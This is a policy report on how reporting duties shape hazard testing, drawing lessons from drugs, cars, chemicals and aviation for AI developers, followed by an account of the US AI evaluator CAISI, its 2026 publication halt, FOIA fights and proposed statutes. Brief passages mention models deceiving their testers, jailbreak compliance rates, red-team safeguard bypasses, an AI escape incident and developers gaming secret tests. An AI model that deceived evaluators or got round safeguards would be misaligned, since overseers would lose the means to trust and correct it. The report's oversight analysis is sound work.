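A company that must report every hazard it finds has a reason not to look. If a developer never tests whether its model can help make a pathogen, it has no transcript to preserve, no result to publish and nothing for an official to act on. Drug companies, carmakers, chemical manufacturers and airlines have had reporting rules for decades, so there is some evidence on how serious this problem is.

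### When a company stops looking

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argues that sellers should have to disclose what they know, but that buyers may need the freedom not to. An oil company, for example, has little reason to pay for a survey of land before bidding on it if it must reveal the results. AI developers are sellers, so on this argument they should disclose too. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal if owners already know something about their asset before they investigate it. That is surely the usual position of a developer, whose engineers have used the model for weeks and can guess what a test would find.

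Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will do. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of firms that disclose nothing, but firms can still withhold bad results because some silent firms haven't tested. If disclosure is mandatory, firms can't hide bad results, so testing is worth less to them and fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society. With the simplest kind of demand curve, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains only half of what its test is worth to society, so it will skip some tests that are worth running.

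Mandatory disclosure also makes buyers less suspicious of firms that haven't tested their products. When firms must report what they know, buyers can assume that a silent firm knows of no problem, so a firm that never tested sells more than it would if disclosure were voluntary. Rules could require AI developers to publish which tests they ran as well as the results, so that customers can see who didn't test.

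Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hazard. Finding the hazard before release saves the developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer can fix the hazard without reporting it, the test saves $5 million on average, more than it costs. Now suppose the law requires a report, and reporting a hazard costs the developer $40 million in delays and bad publicity. The average saving falls to $1 million, less than the cost of the test, so the developer stops testing. In this example, the test pays only if reporting a hazard costs less than $30 million.

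| Rule | Developer's average gain from testing rather than not testing |
|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10% × $50m − $2m = $3m |
| Duty to report, which costs $40m per hazard | 10% × ($50m − $40m) − $2m = −$1m |
| Duty to report, with legal protection that cuts this cost to $15m | 10% × ($50m − $15m) − $2m = $1.5m |
| Duty to report, with stricter liability that raises the avoided loss to $80m | 10% × ($80m − $40m) − $2m = $2m |
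| Duty to report and duty to test, with an average fine of $1.5m for skipping the test | −$1m + $1.5m = $0.5m |

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should always make them disclose the results. In the example, the average fine across all skipped tests, caught or not, has to exceed $1 million. If regulators catch one skipped test in five, the fine for each one caught has to exceed $5 million, five times the maximum under California's SB 53.

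The developer could comply with a duty to test, though, by running a feeble test that costs $200,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of finding the hazard. It would lose only $100,000 on average, compared with $1 million for the proper test, so it would choose the feeble one. Regulators therefore have to specify the test, and they rarely know enough to do it well. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

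### Clinical trials

Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, companies and universities must register many drug and device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must also post each trial's results there, generally within a year of finishing. Outsiders can therefore count missing results, which is impossible for most safety findings.

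In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under a 2017 rule that clarified the law. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent on time and 64 per cent overall. DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* repeated the count in January 2021, when 8,863 trials were due, and found that 39.5 per cent had been reported on time and 68.8 per cent overall. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* cites an online tracker that put compliance at 77.7 per cent in October 2023, but FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the studies that the law very probably covers. These counts use different methods, so they don't show a trend, but each one since 2021 has found between a fifth and a third of results missing.

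FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavorable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), by two lawyers who write about the agency, attributes the missing results to missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. The 2021 figures fit the lawyers' account better. Sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66.5 per cent of results on time, while those with the fewest reported 19.4 per cent, which looks more like a shortage of compliance staff than deliberate suppression. Some missing results are unfavorable, however. The biotech company Ocugen posted the results of a failed eye-drug trial only after the agency sent it a formal notice, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*.

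FDA warnings seem to work very well. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained every preliminary warning the FDA had sent since 2013. Of the 57 recipients with missing trial results, more than 90 per cent had since reported them, and those who did so after the warning typically took about three weeks. The study had no control group, but such quick reporting after a long delay is hard to explain without the warnings.

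Even so, by April 2026 the FDA had sent only 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that is a year late could owe over $3.6 million, but as of April the agency had never collected a fine.

FDA (2024) explained its reluctance when it refused a petition to send at least 250 warnings a year. Its staff must check by hand whether the law covers each trial, and to impose a fine they must gather evidence, find witnesses and go through a hearing and possible appeals. That work is a real burden, but a letter that produces results in three weeks must be among the easiest enforcement tools for any agency to use. The letters may lose their force as more sponsors notice that no fine ever follows.

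The government has also been lenient with the research it funds. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who don't report. RAPS (2022) describes an inspector general's audit of trials that the institutes had funded. Researchers had published 35 sets of results on time and 12 late, and had never published the other 25. The institutes had kept funding new research by those responsible.

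Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, compared drug projects that the 2007 law affected to different degrees, depending on how much information was already public. They found that companies suspended more projects and started fewer new ones after the law passed. They attribute this mainly to companies learning from their rivals' failures, although the theory that disclosure discourages testing predicts the same result. A company that drops its own version of a drug after reading that a rival's didn't work saves money and spares patients a pointless trial. After the rules were later tightened, new trials in the medical conditions where disclosure had been poorest rose by about 12 per cent relative to other conditions.

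Neither finding is much evidence of whether companies will test voluntarily, because the FDA doesn't approve a new drug without trials. Drug companies must test as well as report, so they have much less room to avoid bad results by not testing. Disclosure also seems to have helped outsiders find problems. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* documents more complaints to the FDA about the affected companies' products after 2007, and more recalls.

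### Vehicle defects

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tire failures killed more than 200 people in the United States. The act requires carmakers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so the agency can spot defects early.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) didn't spot the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The agency received data on the defect as early as 2003, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. In 2007 its staff considered an investigation and decided against it. Morgan's *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report* (2015) says that they didn't document why,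 and that the agency stopped monitoring the issue in 2008 when the employee in charge left. GM began its recall in 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths.

The agency had too few people to read the reports it received. Ranucci, summarizing the inspector general's audit, writes that one employee screened all 40,000 to 80,000 consumer complaints each year and immediately discarded 90 per cent of them. If he worked 250 days a year, he screened 160 to 320 complaints a day. The agency also failed to follow standard statistical procedures, so it couldn't tell a real cluster of failures from chance.

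GM deserves much of the blame too. NHTSA admitted that it had failed to push back when the company gave incomplete answers, and the audit didn't examine whether GM had disclosed everything. A 2008 GM training presentation told employees to avoid certain words, including "defect", when writing about safety problems. A reporting duty is probably less likely to make a company cancel its tests than to make engineers describe what they find in words that don't trigger a report.

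Safety Research & Strategies (2015), a consultancy that had been tracking missing submissions since 2013, wrote that carmakers' reports had so little detail that NHTSA's own analysts used them only as supporting evidence. Some carmakers also left out required information. Honda omitted 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, and NHTSA fined it $70 million in January 2015. The year before, NHTSA had fined GM $35 million for reporting its ignition switch defect late. Carmakers recalled nearly 64 million vehicles in 2014, a record. Public anger at GM probably contributed as much as the fines, but the recalls suggest that companies had known about defects they could have reported earlier.

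### Chemical risks

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company must therefore judge what counts as a substantial risk and how much evidence is enough.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and within a few years it had found the chemical in local drinking water. DuPont didn't report either finding at the time, and the EPA learned of them about 20 years later from a lawyer who had obtained the company's files in a lawsuit.

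In 2005 DuPont settled with the EPA, without admitting liability, and agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The fine was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever won, but it came to only about 0.04 per cent of DuPont's annual sales. Private lawsuits cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle some 3,500 injury claims. Those claims relied on a health study of people living near the plant. The study was the most useful testing in the affair, and it was funded by an earlier class-action settlement rather than prompted by the reporting rule.

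The EPA got much better results in 1991, when it offered companies fixed, reduced penalties for each overdue study they handed in, capped at $1 million per company. Companies handed in roughly 10,000 studies. An amnesty like this is hard to repeat, because a company that expects another one has a reason to hold back its reports until it comes.

The chemical industry is also the closest example of companies choosing not to look for hazards. In the mid-2000s, only about 15 per cent of the notices that companies filed before making a new chemical contained any health or safety test data. The law required companies to report bad results but generally didn't require them to run tests unless the EPA demanded it. It's impossible to say how much of the missing data was due to fear of reporting and how much to the cost of testing, but the pattern is what the model predicts when a government requires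 companies to report results but not to test.

### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United then warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, doesn't use the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the violation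 was not deliberate and the person has a clean record over the previous five years.

People have filed more than two million reports since 1976, and now file roughly 100,000 a year. Experienced analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, screen each report and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The number of reports is good evidence that protection encourages people to report, but much weaker evidence that the system prevents crashes, because flying became safer for many reasons and voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

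Protecting companies that report their own violations can also go wrong. The FAA generally forgoes fines against airlines that promptly disclose violations and fix them. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes, then kept flying them for days while an FAA supervisor knowingly let it. The airline later paid $7.5 million. Any similar scheme for AI developers should protect a company only if it stops using the dangerous system until it has fixed the problem.

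Even many candid reports don't help if nobody acts on them. After an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA already had records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

### What carries over to AI

A clear reporting trigger helped less than one might expect. Clinical trials have the clearest of the four, and sponsors still constantly fail to report. But a clear trigger makes those failures visible, so an agency can send a three-week letter instead of remaining unaware for 20 years. Vague triggers do the most damage when reporting is expensive, as it was for DuPont. Aviation's system accepts almost any report, which works because pilots gain by reporting and lose nothing. The AI laws mostly combine a narrow or vague trigger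 with little protection for those who report, which is close to the chemical industry's model.

They also do little to separate the recipient of reports from the enforcer, since California's Attorney General can obtain incident reports and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive them directly. NASA's role would be hard to copy in any case, because removing names from reports works when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With about five leading developers, anyone in the field could identify the company from a report that describes an unusual test or a new kind of agent.

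The incentive to avoid testing may be weaker in AI than in chemicals. Developers who test whether a model can find software flaws also learn how well it codes, which they want to know anyway. Tests for deception or for help with pathogens have less commercial value, so a reporting duty is most likely to discourage those, and a rule that requires testing should list them first.

Liability is a less reliable remedy in AI than in Polinsky and Shavell's model. They find that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, the disclosure rule stops mattering, because customers know they will be compensated. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and the victims may not be its customers. A small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster therefore gives a developer roughly the same incentive as a small chance of bankruptcy.

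Nobody could repeat the Oxford study for AI, because there is no register of safety tests to show which results are missing. Developers run far too many informal experiments to register them all, but they could register each test that their frameworks rely on before running it, including its length and the score that would count as dangerous. If a developer registered a pathogen test in March and had published nothing by June, a regulator could notice and ask why.

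## How the US government's AI evaluator is governed, and how its reports were stopped

A government evaluator has no product to sell, so it has much less reason than a developer to avoid looking for hazards. It can also run the same tests on rival companies' models and compare the results. But in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and no law prevented this.

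### An agency without a statute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress did not create it, and Transformer notes that no statute sets out its responsibilities. The Commerce Secretary can therefore rename it and change its mission without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) says the old AI Safety Institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well as companies, while the new center would be "industry's primary point of contact" and concentrate on national security and American competitiveness.

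Older statutes tell NIST to research AI and develop voluntary standards, but none requires CAISI to publish a test result.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST announced them but does not appear to have published their text, so outsiders must infer what CAISI may disclose. The agreements evidently allow some publication, because NIST announced a joint pre-release test with the UK's institute, and the two institutes published results that winter for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

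NIST also lists a cooperative research and development agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Federal law bars an agency from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information it gets from its partner under this kind of agreement. The law also lets the agency withhold similar information produced by the joint work for up to five years. If CAISI's agreements with developers take the same form, CAISI could keep many of its own test results secret for up to five years.

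CAISI needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download, which probably explains why its most prominent reports since the renaming are about Chinese models. In autumn 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. It also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The public has therefore learned more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models most Americans use.

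### From the missing report to the June halt

NIST had already failed to publish one important set of findings before President Trump took office, and it never released them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST testing program separate from the AI Safety Institute. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

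WIRED broke the story in August 2025, citing anonymous sources who said NIST had held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. If they are right, officials acted on a guess about what their next bosses would dislike, without needing an order. Such self-censorship is much harder to prohibit than an order to suppress a report.

Some of the work appeared in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an academic paper on public red-teaming. The paper describes the Arlington exercise but attributes it only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

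In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May CAISI followed White House instructions to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has been the center's acting director since then.

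Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of testing frontier models. They only have to consult NIST. They must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for sharing them with the public.

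The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, could fall below the threshold if it was bad at hacking. CAISI's broader testing therefore matters even if the NSA is better at judging cyberattacks.

The *Journal* reported the following week that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results within the government. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the White House does not appear to have released any written instruction. Cairncross's office is part of the White House, not the Commerce Department, but he may have had some standing to give the instruction. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report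 that Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, around April to help manage CAISI.

### What stopped, and what still came out

In August, Rep. Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out results on propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter implies that CAISI was still publishing something, which seems at first to contradict the reported halt.

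CAISI's last stand-alone assessment appears to be its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI judged to be about eight months behind the frontier. After the June instruction, it published only one more evaluation, jointly with the UK institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. It tests a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and covers only cyber capabilities. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, its report also included a section on censorship.

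So the halt applied to CAISI's own assessments from June but not to the joint report, and Khanna was objecting to what that exception left out. The UK institute would probably have published its results anyway, so keeping CAISI's name off them would have achieved little. The findings were also convenient for the administration, because Kimi K3 performed far below the best American models.

The White House had asked for the missing tests in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Because of that qualifier, officials could stop publishing without violating the plan.

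The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the executive order, whose main deadlines for frontier testing passed on 1 August. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Either the White House still considers the order unimplemented, or the halt has become permanent without anyone having to announce or defend it.

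### The secret framework and the move toward the White House

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the executive order's voluntary framework for early government access was finished, but would not say what was in it. The official suggested it was unclassified but said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to get the text, and its *Complaint* (2026) says the government had shared it with selected AI companies. The public does not know which companies take part, which "trusted partners" get early access to models, or what legal authority the government relies on.

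In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. In November AP, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

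A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that decision-makers are less likely to ignore officials who work near them. The White House largely ignored CAISI's evaluations when it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. AP notes that the move could also bring the center more money.

But an informal reporting line makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If Lutnick formally orders CAISI to withhold a report, Congress knows whom to question. If a White House aide says on the phone that now would be a bad time to publish, CAISI's staff may comply, and Lutnick can truthfully say he didn't order it.

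### What secrecy protects

Some findings about cyber capabilities are dangerous to publish. If CAISI found that a particular prompt made a popular model write working attacks on hospital software, anyone who read the prompt could use it until the developer fixed the problem. Even a ranking of models can help attackers choose one. Test questions also need some protection, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. The NSA has far more experience than a civilian laboratory in judging such risks, and many of its methods are already classified.

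The expertise argument is weaker for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The danger of helping attackers doesn't justify hiding everything either. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he argues that it should publish the definition of a covered model, the criteria for judging one and the results. He says the main purpose of government testing is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which secret testing can't do. Secrecy also invites suspicion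 of favoritism when the government approves a model and of retaliation when it blocks one.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows that Londoño's approach can work for cyber tests. It found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These findings can help a company's security staff without giving attackers instructions.

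Keeping the framework secret also does little to stop developers from gaming it, because the participating companies have presumably read it. Independent evaluators who might notice its flaws can't read it. Protect Democracy points out that they can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face attack.

If CAISI announced that a model had passed without publishing its methods, readers could not check whether the test was any good. They could trust the result only as far as they trusted CAISI to be independent. To address this, officials would have to let outside experts with security clearances examine the classified methods, or at least publish how long each test ran and what it would have missed.

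### The Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It may withhold material covered by one of nine exemptions, but must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that material. A requester who is refused can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify each exemption it claims. Four exemptions matter most for AI testing.

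| Exemption | What it covers | A likely use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The NSA's cyber benchmarks |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects from disclosure | Company information, if Congress passes a law protecting it |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government | A developer's account of how its safeguards work |
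| 5 | Privileged internal documents, including drafts and advice that precede a decision | An unfinished evaluation report |

Exemption 4 may not cover scores from CAISI's own tests, because it applies only to information that comes from outside the government. A federal appeals court in New York used this reasoning in 2010, when it ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of emergency loans the Fed had made. CAISI could reply that its scores reveal confidential facts about a model that a company supplied.

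Exemption 5 is a worse problem because a report that officials stop before CAISI finishes it remains a draft, and drafts are among the documents that the exemption protects best. A requester could still argue for the release of the test scores, since agencies must usually release facts that they can separate from opinions and advice. But FOIA gives access only to existing records, so a request can't force CAISI to finish a report or run a test.

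The FOIA process can be slow. On 7 August, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked four agencies for the text of the framework and related records. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records would soon be out of date.

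The White House science office then produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly all of them were redacted. The pages showed little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September and reached an agreement with the government, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government sent a list of 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld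 it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.

The Exemption 5 claim looks weak if the document is the final framework. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not protect policies an agency has adopted and now applies. A stronger argument for the government would be that the document is only a draft, or that the agencies have never formally adopted it.

Exemption 1 is harder to overcome because judges usually defer to the government on how disclosure would affect national security. The claim is awkward because an official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified, but parts of it could be classified, or officials could have classified it later. To withhold all seven pages, the government would still have to convince the judge that it could not release a single sentence. No court appears to have ruled yet.

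Moving CAISI's leaders could keep more records from the public. FOIA covers Cairncross's office and the science office, but not the president's closest advisers or the National Security Council. The public generally can't request their records until five years after the president leaves office, when a finding about a model released in 2026 would be mainly of historical interest.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

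The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign counterpart to CAISI. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, but it has far more money. AP puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, for a total of $15 million, and estimates that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

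The extra money seems to produce more findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This probably understates CAISI's work, because vulnerabilities CAISI reported privately might not appear there.

The UK institute also publishes results for named models. In July, UK AISI released cyber results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way. The institute does not publish everything, and the same report cites internal tests from 2025.

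The British institute has kept publishing while working closely with security officials, which weakens the argument that their involvement requires cyber testing to be secret. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Working closely with the White House would therefore not by itself require CAISI to stop publishing.

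But no British statute guarantees this openness either. The institute is part of a government department, so a minister who disliked a report could probably delay it as easily as the White House did.

### Putting CAISI into statute

Congress has considered giving CAISI a firmer legal basis. Section 102 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft of 2 June, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center within 60 days. The center would have to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, and the draft would authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

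These provisions would make the center harder to abolish or leave out of decisions, but not much harder to silence. The Secretary would appoint the director, and the section sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so the White House could still remove a director after four days. The center would have to publish security tools and summaries of audit findings, but not its own evaluations of particular models. It would report each year to two congressional committees on its budget, its goals and new AI capabilities that affect national security. The section would expire after three years.

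Its confidentiality clause could even make publication harder. It would exempt information that a company shares with CAISI from FOIA and forbid CAISI from publishing it without the company's consent. The clause does not specify whether this covers the results of CAISI's own tests on a model the company has provided. A cautious government lawyer would probably conclude that it does, which would let a developer block unfavorable findings about its own model. CAISI could still publish its findings on Chinese models it had downloaded itself.

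The clause would also bar any government from using the shared information to regulate the company activity it concerns. Lawmakers might want this because people report more when the recipient can't punish them, as aviation shows. But if a developer gave CAISI access to a model and CAISI found that the model could break into hospital networks, the Commerce Department might be unable to use that finding to restrict the model. A better clause would protect the documents a company hands over but let CAISI publish its own results and let regulators act on them.

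The draft never became a bill, partly because most Democrats opposed its preemption clause. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would also write CAISI into law, but would fund it with only $20 million. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped members from proposing more. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency.

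## Scientific-integrity rules in US agencies

CAISI has no statute of its own, but it belongs to NIST, which has a scientific-integrity policy. Such policies forbid officials from suppressing, altering or delaying an agency's scientific findings for political reasons. The government's definition of scientific integrity, which Rep. Paul Tonko quotes in the Congressional Record's *Scientific Integrity* (2025), covers doing, managing, using and communicating science. It therefore applies to the official who decides whether to release a report as well as the scientist who wrote it.

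### From edited climate reports to the 2025 order

The rules grew out of disputes over climate science under President George W. Bush. In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil-industry lobbyist, had edited government climate reports to make the science sound less certain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, writes in *Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019) that NASA's inspector general later found the agency's headquarters press office had played down or mischaracterized climate findings from late 2004 to early 2006.

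In 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, a law on science funding and education. Section 1009, reproduced in FindLaw's *Release of scientific research results*, required the White House science office to write principles to prevent the "suppression or distortion" of federal scientists' findings. Each civilian research agency then had to write a policy on releasing its results. Every later government-wide rule has come from the White House.

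| Rule | Type | What it added | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| America COMPETES Act, section 1009 (2007) | Statute | Principles against suppression; a release policy at each civilian research agency | Congress |
| Obama memorandum (2009) | Presidential policy | Agency procedures for dealing with violations | Any president |
| White House guidance (2010) | Policy | Political appointees should not suppress or alter findings | The White House |
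| Biden memorandum (2021) | Presidential policy | A task force to review and strengthen agencies' policies | Any president; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| White House framework (2023) | Policy | A common definition and a model policy | The White House; the 2025 order told agencies to reconsider policies written under Biden |
| "Restoring Gold Standard Science" (2025) | Executive order | Standards for good science; political control of complaints | Any president |

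A president can't cancel section 1009, but it is vague. It sets no penalties, creates no complaint process and leaves the White House to write the principles, even though the pressure to suppress a finding often starts there.

After the 2010 guidance, 24 departments and agencies wrote integrity policies. Berman writes in the law-review article *Shielding Science* that many appointees in the first Trump administration ignored these policies with few consequences. The Biden administration's reports did little to address this. The 2023 framework said only that agencies should clearly state the consequences of a violation, without suggesting any.

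Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), returned agencies to the scientific-integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. Each agency head must now put a "senior appointee", normally a political one, in charge of the process for judging violations. That process is the "sole and exclusive" way to handle a complaint unless a statute requires otherwise.

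The order defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes leaving out results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. An official who cut the worst score from a CAISI report might be committing falsification, but blocking the whole report probably wouldn't qualify. The older policies that ban suppression still apply only where they don't conflict with the order.

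### How a complaint works

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, has a detailed complaint process. The table is based on NOAA's *Procedural Handbook for NAO 202-735D.2* (2021), which predates the 2025 order.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone inside or outside NOAA, anonymously if they wish | 90 days after discovering the problem |
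| Assessment | Scientific-integrity officer | 30 days |
| Choice of an inquiry team | Scientific-integrity officer | 30 days |
| Inquiry | The team, with the officer in the chair | 90 days |
| Investigation | A panel with a chair and at least two other members | 120 days |
| Decision | A senior NOAA official outside the chain of command of both sides | 30 days |
| Discipline | A manager in the accused person's own reporting line | No deadline |

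If every stage lasts as long as the handbook allows, a decision takes about 300 days from the complaint, plus time for legal review and replies. The officer can also extend the deadlines.

A complainant must show that someone departed significantly from accepted scientific practice and knew, or should have known, it. Disagreeing with a management decision isn't enough. A supervisor who tells a scientist to drop one project and start another generally doesn't violate the rules, even if the first project was about to produce an embarrassing result.

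The integrity officer has little power to order anything. The officer can open an inquiry, propose remedies and, with a superior's approval, refer a case to an outside body, but can't discipline anyone. The handbook also doesn't authorize the officer to publish a report that the agency's leaders have blocked.

Political appointees usually escape sanction because the last stage, deciding on the penalty, falls to the offender's superiors. A manager has good reason to punish a junior scientist who invents data. But when the head of an agency suppresses a finding at the White House's request, the superiors who would decide on the penalty are the people who wanted the finding suppressed.

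### Hurricane Dorian

On 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states, harder than expected. Worried residents contacted the Birmingham office of NOAA's National Weather Service, which tweeted that Alabama would see no impacts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet.

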